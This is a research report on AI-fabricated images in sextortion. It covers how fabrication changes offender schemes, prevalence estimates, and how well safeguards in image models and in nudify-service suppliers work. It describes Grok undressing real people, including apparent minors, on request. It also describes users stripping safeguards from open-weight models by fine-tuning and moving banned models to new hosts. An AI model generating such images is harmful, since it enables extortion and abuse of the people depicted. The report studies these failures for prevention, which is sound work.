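Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Traces of Abuse* that fabricating images removes the first of the two phases of an ordinary sextortion scheme. In that phase, offender and victim meet, usually move to a second platform and exchange intimate pictures. In the second, the offender demands money. With generative AI, the offender needs only a reference photograph and some way to reach the victim, which a public social media account can provide. To get the pictures, he uses an image service instead of talking to the victim. As far as the researchers know, generative AI has not affected the payment stage.

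The paper is mainly about the evidence that police lose when the conversation disappears. Its argument rests on invented scenarios based on earlier research, so it shows what an offender could do and still needs checking against real cases.

The evidence supports the claim about payment. The people behind the Singapore letters had fabricated images but still needed bank accounts that couldn't be traced to them. Police investigated 12 people suspected of supplying such accounts, or SIM cards for the scheme, in return for actual or promised commissions. The later emails asked for payment to a cryptocurrency wallet instead, a method offenders already used with real images. However, the emails demanded 50,000 USDT, about 70 times the median demand in the Scam Survivors reports. The offenders may have thought senior officials had more money and more to lose.

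The claim about the first phase is only partly right. It fits the Singapore cases and the British school, where the offenders needed only public photographs and a public address. It doesn't fit the four Australian victims, because the offenders had befriended or at least met each of them first. Neither group is enough to establish which pattern is more common, because four interviews are too few, and officials and schools publish their contact details, which makes them easier to reach than most people.

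The mismatch probably arises because the conversation does more than produce an image. It opens a private channel that the victim will read, and it often gives the offender access to a friend list. It also makes a fake picture more believable, because the victim really did talk to the offender. Lincoln had been on a video call with a stranger, and he described the fake as looking "as if I'd sent them a naked photo". Admitting the call to a friend would have made the picture more convincing.

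An offender who skips the conversation before the threat may need to start one afterwards. The senders of the Singapore letters asked victims to get in touch and did not tell them where to send the money. The senders of the 2026 emails asked only for a reply. A photograph can therefore replace the exchange of pictures, but the offender often still has to talk to the victim.

### Acquaintances who never had an image

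For offenders who know the victim, fabrication removes the need to get real images through a relationship. In the New Zealand court cases, nearly all the offenders already had real images from a relationship. Flynn and colleagues found that perpetrators and victims described revenge as a motive both after a break-up and after someone had turned down a romantic approach. Some of the people who were turned down would never have had a real image to use.

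Eight of the 15 victims had received threats to create an image. An offender can make such a threat without having made an image, but it becomes sextortion only if he attaches a demand. Zara, one of the eight, had rejected a friend. He told her that he could make a naked picture of her, that people wouldn't be able to tell it was fake, and that he would say it had come from her. Her account doesn't include a demand. She thought he wanted to hurt her and make her feel helpless.

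The perpetrators found the software easy to use. One searched Google, found a website and uploaded a picture. Seven of the ten had also shared real intimate images without consent. People like these seven can use fabricated images in addition to real ones, so a safeguard that blocked fabrication would still leave them with the real images they already have.

### Why a false image can still work

Fabrication mainly helps offenders by greatly increasing the number of possible victims. Its main weakness is that the victim knows the picture is false. The offender therefore has to rely on the victim's fear of what other people will think, rather than the fear that they will learn something true, as they would from a real image.

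By a rough calculation, an offender who uses fabricated images can get as many paying victims as one who uses real images, even if a much smaller share of the people he threatens pay. The student in Lagos estimated that five of every 50 people he followed were willing to chat. If all five sent a picture and 30% of them paid, as in the Danish police cases, he would have 1.5 paying victims for every 50 people. If he instead sent fabricated images to all 50, he would get the same number if 3% paid. If only two of the five had sent a picture, a rate of 1.2% would be enough.

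Police in Singapore mentioned one loss among more than 170 reports of the letters, or about 0.6%. That is below both break-even rates, but the estimate is weak because people who paid may have been too ashamed to report it, and many recipients may have thrown the letter away without telling the police. A lower rate could also be good enough for the offender, because he saves days of conversation and can demand more. The student says he got a few hundred dollars for his 11 days of messages, while the offenders in Singapore received $20,000 from one person.

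The interviews by Flynn and colleagues help explain why someone would pay over a picture they know is fake, but a recruitment company found the participants, who reported their own behaviour and experiences, and the sample doesn't represent Australia or anywhere else. Only victims mentioned money as a motive. None of the ten perpetrators interviewed had offended for money, so the interviews show how it feels to receive these threats but not how financially motivated offenders think.

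The victims' first problem is that other people may believe the picture is real. Stella said the fakes her former partner made looked very much like her. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft study in which people correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. The study tested images in general, not sexual pictures of someone the viewer knew. Its participants knew that some of the pictures might be fake, while a relative who suddenly receives a nude photograph may never consider it.

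A picture can also humiliate someone even when nobody believes it. Stella thought her former partner wanted to shame her in front of her family as she was leaving him. Explaining that the image is false doesn't easily undo this, because victims then have to discuss a sexual picture of themselves with their parents or colleagues. The prospect of that conversation may be enough to frighten a teenager. One of the perpetrators thought instead that a fake did harm if people took it for real, but not if it was clearly a joke. He had made such images of a friend, so he had a motive to see it that way.

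The offender may also carry out the threat, as happened to Lincoln. Eight of the 15 victims said someone had shared fabricated images of them. This figure covers every kind of abuse in the study, including pranks and revenge, so it doesn't measure how often financial offenders release fakes. But it does mean that victims can't safely assume an offender won't share an image because it is fake.

Shame and poor help can leave victims to decide alone whether to pay. Three of the victims tried to report the crime to the police, who took no action. One officer advised changing a phone number, and another told the victim to delete the photo. Zara was too embarrassed to tell anyone. A person in that position has no one to confirm that the image is a known type of fraud and that paying rarely ends the extortion.

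Offenders may threaten to do more than release the image. Heacock's father said that the offender threatened to harm the family as well as release the pictures, according to Good Morning America. Knowing that a picture is fake does not reduce the fear of such harm.

The interviews explain why a victim might comply, but their published accounts include no victim who paid. The evidence of compliance is the $50 that Heacock sent, the $20,000 loss in Singapore and the minister's remark that others there had transferred money. These cases show that some people comply with a fabricated image, but we can't tell from them whether it works half as well as a real one or a fiftieth as well. That ratio matters for prevention because, if it is very low, most fabricated threats will fail without any new measure, though they can still seriously harm the people who receive them.

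### The tracks compared

Every track in the table below requires a way to reach the victim and someone whose opinion the victim cares about. Only the tracks that aim at money need a way to collect it, so payment controls would do nothing about Strahler's demands or the emails that asked for a reply. Image safeguards can't affect a scheme that uses only real pictures.

| Track | First contact | Obtaining an image | Audience for the threat | What the offender wants | Evidence |
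|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image, stranger | Necessary; a generated persona could make it slightly cheaper | Victim sends it | Friends and family | Money | Many cases, but only warnings and forum discussion for the generated persona |
| Fabricated image, no earlier contact | Offender skips it and uses a public address | Offender makes it from a public photo | Workplace or the public | Money or a reply | Letters and emails in Singapore |
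| Fabricated image after contact | Necessary | Offender makes it, sometimes after the victim refuses to send one | Friends on social media | Money | Four victims in Flynn and colleagues; victim reports to the FBI |
| Fabricated images of pupils, school as payer | Offender skips it and uses the school's address | Offender makes many from the school's website | The public | Money | British school case |
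| Fabricated image to force real ones | Varies | Offender makes the first, victim supplies the rest | Family and others | Real sexual images | Strahler's case for adults; mainly warnings for children |
| Real image, altered | Same as in the track it strengthens | Offender still needs a real image | Same as in the track it strengthens | Money or further images | One group in Flynn and colleagues, without a demand; otherwise general statements |
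| Fabricated image, acquaintance or former partner | Already made | Offender makes it, or only threatens to | People both of them know | Usually revenge or control | Interviews by Flynn and colleagues, often without a demand |

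## How many sextortion cases involve fabricated images?

No source directly measures the share of sextortion cases that involve fabricated images. The closest published figures range from 11% to 41% of cases, but they cover only teenagers and count different things. The true share is the upper limit on the proportion of cases that measures aimed at image software could prevent.

### The Australian survey

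The highest figure comes from the Australian Institute of Criminology's survey of 16- to 18-year-olds. A polling company ran it in mid-2024 with members of online panels, who answer surveys for rewards. About 24% of eligible invitees finished it. The researchers set quotas for age, sex and place of residence, then dropped the respondents they had first reached through parents. The remaining 1,953 included slightly more women and 18-year-olds than the quotas called for.

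The researchers asked respondents whether anyone had ever threatened to share an intimate image or video of them unless they met a demand, such as for money or photos. Of the 1,953 respondents, 220 said yes. Of these, 91 (41.4%) said the material had been digitally manipulated, 50.9% said it had not, and 6.8% did not know.

With only 220 victims, chance alone could move the figure by about 6.5 percentage points in either direction:

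1.96 × √(0.414 × 0.586 / 220) = 0.065

This gives a range of about 35% to 48%. The calculation assumes a random sample, but the panel consists of volunteers. It also ignores all errors that a larger sample would not reduce. Teenagers who join panels may differ from those who don't, victims may misremember events from several years ago or misjudge the image, and respondents may not all understand "digitally manipulated" in the same way.

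Victims who had met the offender only online reported manipulated material more often than those who knew the offender in person (47.2% against 32.0%). This fits the idea that strangers have more reason to fabricate images because they have none from a relationship. The difference between men (37.8%) and women (43.5%) could be due to chance.

Another result from the survey allows a rough check. Among respondents who had ever shared intimate material, 25.1% had experienced sextortion, compared with 6.1% of those who had not. For these rates to average 11.3% across the sample, about 27% of respondents must have shared such material, which means that about 39% of the victims never had. Unless some of these victims did not want to admit sending a picture, offenders must have threatened them with something else, which could be a fabricated image, a covert recording, a stolen file or a bluff. A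 high share of fabricated images is therefore possible but not confirmed.

The survey also offers weak evidence that threats with manipulated images work. Half of the victims faced a demand for something of financial value, and 43.6% a demand for more intimate material. One in five complied, more often by sending intimate material (15.5% of all victims) than money (5.0%). Most of those who sent something of value sent $50 or less. The researchers did not publish separate compliance rates for manipulated and unaltered images. But victims of online strangers complied about as often as victims of people they knew (19.7% and 20.0%), even though the strangers used manipulated material more. If such material were nearly useless as a threat, the rate for strangers would probably be lower. The evidence is weak because the two groups differ in many other ways.

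### Reports to NCMEC from 2020 to 2023

The lowest and oldest figure comes from Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024). Researchers from Thorn and NCMEC searched more than 15 million CyberTipline reports from 2020 to 2023 for cases of sextortion of minors. Only 31% of the cases they found included an explanation of how the offender got the image. In 11% of that group, the victim had sent nothing and the offender used an image that was "in some way fake or inauthentic". In 70%, the victim appeared to have sent a picture in return for one from the offender, and 6% involved hacked accounts or stolen images.

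The 11% includes more than fabricated images in the strict sense. Some offenders sent a sexual picture of another person and threatened to say it showed the victim. Other pictures were crude composites that nobody would take for a photograph. Since the 11% is a share of only 31% of the cases, about 3% of all sextortion reports explicitly described a fake.

It is hard to guess whether the error in the other 69% makes fakes look too rare or too common. Companies filed 85% of the sextortion reports, and a platform that can read a chat can detect a boy sending a photograph more easily than an offender altering one on his own computer, which would make fakes look too rare. But a victim who sent nothing has good reason to say so, while one who sent a picture may prefer to leave that out, which would make fakes look too common.

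The data end in August 2023, two months after the FBI's notice about fabricated images, so the 11% figure comes from a time when nudify services and image generators were harder to use than they are now.

### Why the two figures differ

The passage of time can explain at most part of the gap. For 156 of the Australian victims (70.9%), the latest incident happened more than a year before the survey, and so before mid-2023. Their experiences largely fall in the same years as Thorn's reports. Even if all 64 of the other victims had faced manipulated material, 27 of the 91 cases would be among the 156, a share of 17%, which is still above 11%. If fewer of the 64 had faced it, the share would be higher and time would explain less.

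Differences in victims and offenders don't help explain the gap. About 90% of the victims in the NCMEC reports were boys aged 14 to 17, but the men in the Australian survey reported manipulation more than three times as often. Offenders in tipline reports are mostly strangers, and in the survey strangers used manipulated material more than acquaintances did, so comparing cases with similar offenders would widen the gap.

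The wording probably explains much of it, because "digitally manipulated" covers any edit, including a crop, a filter or a caption. Such edits are common in sextortion. IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, which describes the images that British children submit to a removal service, reports that boys regularly send in grids assembled by offenders. A grid combines a real sexual picture of the boy with a photograph of his face, a screenshot of his contact list and threatening text. A teenager who had received one could truthfully tell the Australian researchers that the offender had manipulated the material, though the nude was genuine. The grid is not a fabricated image by the definition used here, because it shows nothing that didn't happen. Offenders can make one without an image generator, so safeguards in generators would not stop them.

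Victims' accounts of whether an image is fake can also be unreliable. Someone who once appeared on a video call may not know whether the offender recorded the call or fabricated the image, and 15 of the Australian victims said they didn't know. Others may say a real picture is fake because that is easier to tell a parent or a helpline, or even to write in an anonymous questionnaire. Reporting a fake picture as real seems rarer, since people who have never taken a nude picture of themselves can usually be confident that one isn't real.

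Finally, the two sources cover different cases. The survey includes threats that victims never reported to anyone, some of them clumsy or quickly forgotten. A person who receives an obviously false picture and blocks the sender has little reason to contact a tipline. If victims of fabricated images report less often than victims of real ones, the survey better reflects how many threats offenders make with fabricated images, while the tipline data better reflect the cases in which victims need help.

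### Newer evidence from Britain

Report Remove, run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the counselling service Childline, lets people under 18 in the UK submit sexual images of themselves so that analysts can have them blocked or taken down. Since 2025, children have been able to mark an image as faked. The IWF counts an image as faked if the child believes someone made or altered it with AI, nudify tools or other editing. Analysts confirm that the image is illegal, but they rely on the child's judgement that it is fake.

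In 2025 the service received 1,894 reports, and in 397 of them (21%) the child believed at least one image was fake. Analysts confirmed illegal material in 1,175 reports, of which 221 (19%) included a suspected fake. The share was also 19% in the first nine months of the year (161 of 846 confirmed reports), according to IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025).

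These percentages cover every kind of report, including pictures passed around by classmates and pictures that a child only fears might spread. Analysts tagged 394 of the 1,175 confirmed reports as sextortion, based mainly on what the child wrote, so they will have missed cases in which the child did not mention a threat. The IWF hasn't published how many of the 394 also involved a suspected fake. The number could be anywhere from zero to all 221, or up to 56% of the sextortion reports. If suspected fakes were as common in sextortion reports as in the rest, there would have been about 74 such cases in the year.

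Whether suspected fakes are as common in sextortion reports as in Report Remove overall depends partly on the sex of the victims. Boys made 98% of the sextortion reports in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images elsewhere online in the first half of 2026, and that girls appeared in 98% of those where analysts recorded age and sex. If the suspected fakes in Report Remove also came mostly from girls, few of them could be sextortion cases, because girls made only about eight of the 394 sextortion reports. The IWF's published figures don't divide the suspected fakes by sex.

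From January to June 2026, Report Remove received 420 reports with suspected fakes, more than in the whole of 2025 and about 2.4 times that year's half-year average. Analysts confirmed illegal material in 268 of them. But IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* announced in October that sextortion reports had also already passed their 2025 total, with boys making up 95%, so the half-year count of these reports has at least doubled too.

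Both increases could have happened even if the share of fakes stayed the same, because more children are using Report Remove. The IWF has promoted the service to police forces and schools, and thinks this probably contributed to the 66% rise in reports in 2025. Sextortion's share of confirmed reports did rise, from 23% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026). The charity began recording fakes only in 2025, so their share can't yet be compared across years.

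### Canada, and adults

In October 2026, Canada's tipline for child exploitation, Cybertip.ca, said that offenders increasingly fabricate explicit pictures of young people instead of tricking or pressuring them into sending real ones. Offenders often need only a profile picture to do this, according to Desai (2026), in *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*. Teenagers told the tipline that offenders had taken photographs from Instagram, Telegram, X and Discord.

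Desai's article gives neither the number nor the share of cases that involve fabricated images, so "increasingly" could mean a rise from 2% to 5% or from 20% to 50%. It adds to the limited evidence that victims comply with threats based on such images. Many of the young people who contacted the tipline said they had sent money to stop the pictures from spreading. They are not representative of everyone who receives such a threat, because people who have paid and are still receiving demands have more reason to seek help.

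No source gives an estimate for adults. The largest survey is the ten-country one run by researchers at RMIT University in Australia. Henry, Ray and Stevens warn in *New study shows one in seven people have been victims of sextortion* that nudify tools are making the crime easier, but they do not say how many of the victims had faced a fabricated image. They found that the most common offender was a current or former partner. In the New Zealand court cases, partners usually already had real images, which would keep the share of fabricated images down.

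Adults also receive threats when no image exists. Henry and colleagues mention partners who threaten to share nonexistent pictures, and scammers who claim to have proof that the victim visited pornographic sites. A survey that asked only whether the image was real or fake would misclassify these cases.

### NCMEC's 1.5 million AI reports

The biggest number in public debate does not measure sextortion at all. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 that it linked to both generative AI and child sexual exploitation. Its breakdown shows what they contained:

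| Content of the reports | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports from Amazon's AI services with no information that anyone could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | more than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone had used it | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from uploaded pictures and text prompts | more than 30,000 |
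| Abuse images found in AI training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

The breakdown has no category for sextortion. Some cases of blackmail with a fabricated image may be among the users who generated abuse images, or in the group with too little information, but nobody can count them from these categories. The total number of AI reports would be a misleading substitute, because it is almost 19 times the number of sextortion reports of every kind that NCMEC's CyberTipline received in 2025, which was a little over 80,000.

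Growth rates based on this category need the same caution. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) covers a study by Childlight, a research institute on child sexual exploitation, which warned that limited data and gaps in the law obscure the scale of the abuse. A rise of that size can come from companies starting to scan and report, as happened with trafficking reports after the REPORT Act. The 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025 do include sextortion, but it makes up less than 6% of them.

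### A range to use as coverage

Three sources give a share that can serve as a starting point.

| Source | Victims | Period | What counted as fake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | Minors in reports to NCMEC, mostly boys of 14 to 17 | 2020 to August 2023 | Victim sent nothing and the image was fake or inauthentic | 11% of reports that explained how the offender got the image |
| IWF | People under 18 in the UK who reported a sexual image of themselves, with or without blackmail | 2025 | The child believed that at least one image was fake | 21% of all reports, 19% of confirmed ones |
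| Australian Institute of Criminology | Panel members aged 16 to 18 who had ever experienced sextortion | Any time up to mid-2024 | The victim said the material was digitally manipulated | 41% |

The 11% is probably too low for today, because fabrication has become easier and two tiplines describe more of it. The 41% is probably too high for fully fabricated images, because it includes edited versions of real ones. A range of 10% to 40% of sextortion cases against teenagers is therefore reasonable. For calculations that need one number, 20% is a fair choice. That estimate is based on the only recent count in which children said directly whether an image was fake. Most reports in that count were not tagged as sextortion, so new data could easily change the figure. The range does not extend to adults.

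The range is wider than the 35% to 48% from the sampling calculation because it allows for differences in definition and in who reports, which matter much more here than sample size.

Even these percentages are upper limits on the share of cases that safeguards in image models could prevent, because some offenders fabricate images with ordinary editing software and others could fall back on real images they already have. Measures that stop teenagers from sending real pictures to strangers could prevent at most the remaining 60% to 90% of cases, minus those in which the offender has no image at all.

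## Can safeguards in image models prevent the fabrication?

Safeguards in image models can affect only the sextortion cases that involve a fabricated image, perhaps 10% to 40% of cases against teenagers. How many of these they stop depends largely on who runs the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can intervene at several points, from choosing the training pictures to closing a user's account. The company loses most of these options once anyone can download the model's files.

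### What each safeguard needs

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data. Developers remove sexual pictures, especially images of child abuse, so that the model has no examples of what to draw under a person's clothes. The choice of training pictures can greatly affect what a model is able to produce. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an undressing app from 2019 that couldn't produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

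Filtering depends on developers being willing to check billions of pictures before an expensive training run. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that a widely used collection of 5 billion captioned pictures contained links to child abuse images. Its publishers later cleaned it, but by then developers had trained early versions of a popular open-weight model on it. Removing the abuse images isn't enough, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and pictures of naked adults may be able to combine the two. A developer that wants its model to make adult content therefore has to protect children in some other way.

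Developers can also train the model to refuse. This works only if the model recognises the same request in many wordings and is cautious with any photograph of a real person, since a picture can't show whether that person consented. The best-known models don't always refuse. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures.

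Separate software can check the request and the uploaded photograph before the model runs, and the finished picture before the user receives it. The second check catches forbidden pictures that came from harmless-looking requests. Both checks need a clear rule about what the company forbids. Such a rule is hard to write for swimwear but much easier for nudes, which most sextortion depends on.

Finally, the company can close an account and report its user to a tipline. This requires records of what the user did, an account that leads to a real person, and enough detail for police to follow up. Companies do notice such users, and have reported attempts to generate abuse images to NCMEC. But a ban by one company does little if the others don't know about it, because an offender like James Strahler, with his two dozen AI platforms, can switch to another.

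### Grok: a company-run model with weak safeguards

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. A researcher noticed in May 2025 that Grok would undress people in photographs when X users asked, according to Michigan Public (2026). That summer xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to its image generator.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the increase to Musk sharing a generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in other people's photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

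Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a random sample of 20,000 and a broader definition that included men and children, and arrived at 65%, or more than 3 million. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes these as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That description is too firm, because the Center counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexual, and with only 101 such images of children in the sample, chance alone could move the total by about a fifth in either direction.

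X first responded on 8 January by limiting Grok's image tools on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. According to TechSpot, X did this because it holds these users' details and card information and can identify them. But non-paying users could still make a few public requests, and the separate Grok app remained open to everyone. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reported that this rule also applied to paying users.

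The measures clearly reduced the share of revealing images on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of the images in a late-December sample showed people in minimal clothing, compared with less than 10% by 13 and 14 January, so most of the fall came before the 14 January announcement could have had much effect.

AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app, which people could use privately, could produce far more explicit pictures than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. Private use suits an extorter better, because a public request on X would show the victim and everyone else where the picture came from. X's first restrictions therefore mainly affected public requests, the use least suited to sextortion.

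After the January announcement, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. It blocked 18% of requests in the first round and 33% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person in the picture was particularly vulnerable.

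The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined every one. Other companies' safeguards could therefore already block such requests, at least when they were this blunt. The test is limited as evidence about sextortion because the reporters did not ask for nudity, and they did not try to disguise what they wanted, as a determined offender might.

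### Pressure from Apple and from governments

Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, Senator Ron Wyden's office announced. Apple told the senators in a letter dated 30 January that it had already found both apps in breach of its rules. It rejected xAI's first update and then a second version of Grok, warning that it could remove the app. It approved a later version that it considered much improved. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, which describes the letter, reports that NBC News could still get around some of the restrictions.

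Governments also acted, at very different speeds. Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then lifted their blocks after X's announcement. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to ask how the company would prevent such images. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations in January. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

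The effect of Apple's threat is hard to separate from that of the public outcry and the government action, because all three came within a few weeks. Apple did have one advantage over the regulators, which was that it could refuse an update the day it arrived, and xAI had to satisfy it to stay on the iPhone. But Apple didn't control the website. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still on Grok's platform.

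### What happens when the files are public

xAI could change Grok within days, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do once people have the files. Checks on requests and pictures run on the user's own computer, if at all, and the user can remove them. There is no account to close and no record to report. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, conclude that filters which make sexual images of real people harder to create with closed models are often ineffective with open ones.

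Data filtering and refusal training do remain in the files, but users can undo them through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of pictures. Data filtering should be harder to undo, because the user has to teach the model something it never learned rather than restore something it was trained to withhold. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* supports this by citing a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, which found that filtering made language models more resistant to tampering but not immune. That is only indirect evidence about image models.

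Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 fabricated sexual images and videos from an anonymous forum between late January and early March 2026. Software that guesses which model made a video attributed 66.5% of the videos to a single open-weight model. Its developers had reported removing all inappropriate content from the training data, but other people had since fine-tuned it to make sexual videos. Filtering the training data did not keep the model from becoming the forum's main tool for making videos. It may have delayed this or made it more expensive, but the forum data can't show by how much.

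Image models may not even need fine-tuning to produce harmful pictures. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared 170 models that their makers advertised for prohibited uses with the general-purpose models they were built on. An AI judge rated the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. On requests in the specialised models' own fields, those models averaged 3.42 and the general-purpose ones 3.07. The gap is small, so much of the capability was already in the models that the original developers released. The test covered violence and other harms as well as nudity, however, so the averages are weak evidence about any single use.

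Better filtering of future models also leaves the existing ones in circulation. When engine immobilisers were introduced, thieves at first turned to older cars, which eventually wore out. Model files don't wear out, so an offender who is satisfied with the quality of a picture made in 2024 can keep using the same software indefinitely. Filtering would help only if offenders came to need something newer, for example to make convincing video.

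### Thousands of models of real people

Fine-tuning also lets people build models of a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 such models on two large model-sharing sites, using data up to December 2024. Nearly all were on one site, and together they had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. Of roughly 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Most subjects were actresses, singers and other well-known people, but at least one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

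The researchers generated no images. They relied on the labels uploaders had chosen, above all the tag "celebrity", so the 35,000 models are of real people but not necessarily for making nudes. Only 14.5% were tagged "sexy", and far fewer "nude". But the site prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to advertise that purpose.

For sextortion, the audit mostly shows how easily people alter open-weight models. A variant trained on a film star can't be used to threaten a 16-year-old boy, and few offenders who contact hundreds of strangers would build a separate model for each. They don't need to, because current tools can make a nude from a single photograph, as Cui and colleagues note. On the forum, 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who weren't celebrities.

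The site in the audit banned models of real people in 2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that later found about 5,000 of them on another host. The paper had earlier counted 33,804 such models on the site, so about 15% reappeared on that host. The total share that reappeared is probably higher, since users could have moved models to several places, and the ban could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Still, the ban probably made many of the other models harder for newcomers to find.

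Wang and colleagues measured the same kind of movement on a larger scale, collecting 23,947 models advertised for prohibited uses from eight sites. When the site from the audit tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025, someone copied many of its models to an archive the next day. Those copies made up about half of the prohibited models that appeared on the eight sites that month. New uploads to the original site barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. By May 2026, 12% of the models in the collection were still available after being banned on the site they came from. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, users shared sexual models almost entirely through one archive, where 63% of the models had been deleted at the source at least once.

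Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should focus on blocking harmful models before publication. A little evidence suggests this can work. The site in the audit said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there meant for realistic pictures of minors. Wang and colleagues later counted 1,105 models that advertised minors in sexual contexts, but they searched more sites and didn't limit their count to models for realistic pictures.

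### How many cases could safeguards prevent?

Nobody has measured coverage, block rate or substitution for sextortion itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for blackmail is well documented but that systematic data on its extent are limited. The other evidence still allows a rough calculation for safeguards in company-run models.

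Coverage is the share of cases with a fabricated image multiplied by the share of those images that come from a company-run model. On the forum, two families of open-weight models accounted for about 58% of the images whose source the software could estimate. Company-run models therefore accounted for at most 42%, and probably less, because some of the rest came from other open-weight models. The estimate excludes pictures in which only the clothing was replaced, the kind most like a nudify service's output, because the software can't reliably trace them. The forum's users also aren't extorters, who may rely more on ready-made websites.

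The block rate was 100% for three chatbots in the Reuters test, but it would be lower against people who try harder, so the table uses 90%. The substitution rate is a guess. For an offender who makes a living from sextortion, 80% seems more realistic than 50%, because he has plenty of alternatives, including real images.

| Share of cases with a fabricated image | Cases prevented if 80% of blocked offenders succeed another way | Cases prevented if 50% do |
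|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 in 100 | 1.9 in 100 |
| 20% | 1.5 in 100 | 3.8 in 100 |
| 40% | 3.0 in 100 | 7.6 in 100 |

These are small numbers, and even the largest depends on generous assumptions. But they understate what existing safeguards achieve, because today's cases don't include the ones that refusals prevented. Several large companies already refuse such requests, so offenders who would have used their models have either given up or gone elsewhere. The Grok episode gives an idea of what might happen without these refusals. Grok posted 14 times as many images in nine days once people realised that a short public request was enough.

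Many of those users were probably not committed offenders. They joined in because it was easy, others were doing it and nothing prevented it, so a refusal might well have stopped them. The same is probably true of some teenagers who make pictures of classmates, and of people who act on impulse after a rejection. Safeguards should therefore prevent a larger share of abuse by acquaintances than of financial sextortion by strangers, though no study has followed people after a refusal to see what they did next.

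Using a company-run model also leaves records, which can partly replace the conversation that police lose as evidence when an offender fabricates the image. The company may hold his account details, payment record, uploaded photograph and the time of the upload. Newswav reported that X gave this as a reason for its restrictions, saying that people who abused Grok could be "held accountable". Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves such traces only on his own computer.

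Running a model at home, however, takes some skill and a fairly powerful computer. According to Cui and colleagues, the leading open-weight video model requires more memory than many users have. The men the BBC filmed in Makoko were working on laptops and phones, and people in their position would find it much easier to pay a website to make the images. The website's operator may well be using an open-weight model, but it runs on the operator's servers, where every check described above is possible again. Wang and colleagues found two companies that rented out access to 3,930 of the models in the researchers' collection.

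## Can nudify services be cut off from hosting, app stores and card payments?

Nudify services rely mostly on other companies to rent them servers, register their web addresses, bring them customers through search engines and advertisements, and process their payments. These companies could refuse to deal with them. A supplier is a chokepoint only if many services depend on it and can't easily replace it. Audits of the market show clearly that many services share the same suppliers, but provide much less evidence about how easily they could switch.

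### How the business works

Ding and colleagues mapped the technologies behind fabricated sexual images and found 11 categories with five roles:

- Creation: training datasets, AI models, and interfaces, meaning the apps and websites through which people use a model.
- Distribution: the platforms and sites where people share the images.
- Discovery: forums for people who make such images, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
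- Infrastructure: developer platforms, which host code and models, and critical service providers, such as hosting, domain name and sign-in companies.
- Money: payment processors.

On this map, a nudify service is an interface, and it relies on most of the other categories.

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 easily found nudify websites in July 2024 without uploading any photographs. Fourteen had free features. Eight would generate a nude image for free but blurred or watermarked it until the customer paid. The cheapest paid plans averaged 31 cents per image, ranging from 6 cents to a dollar.

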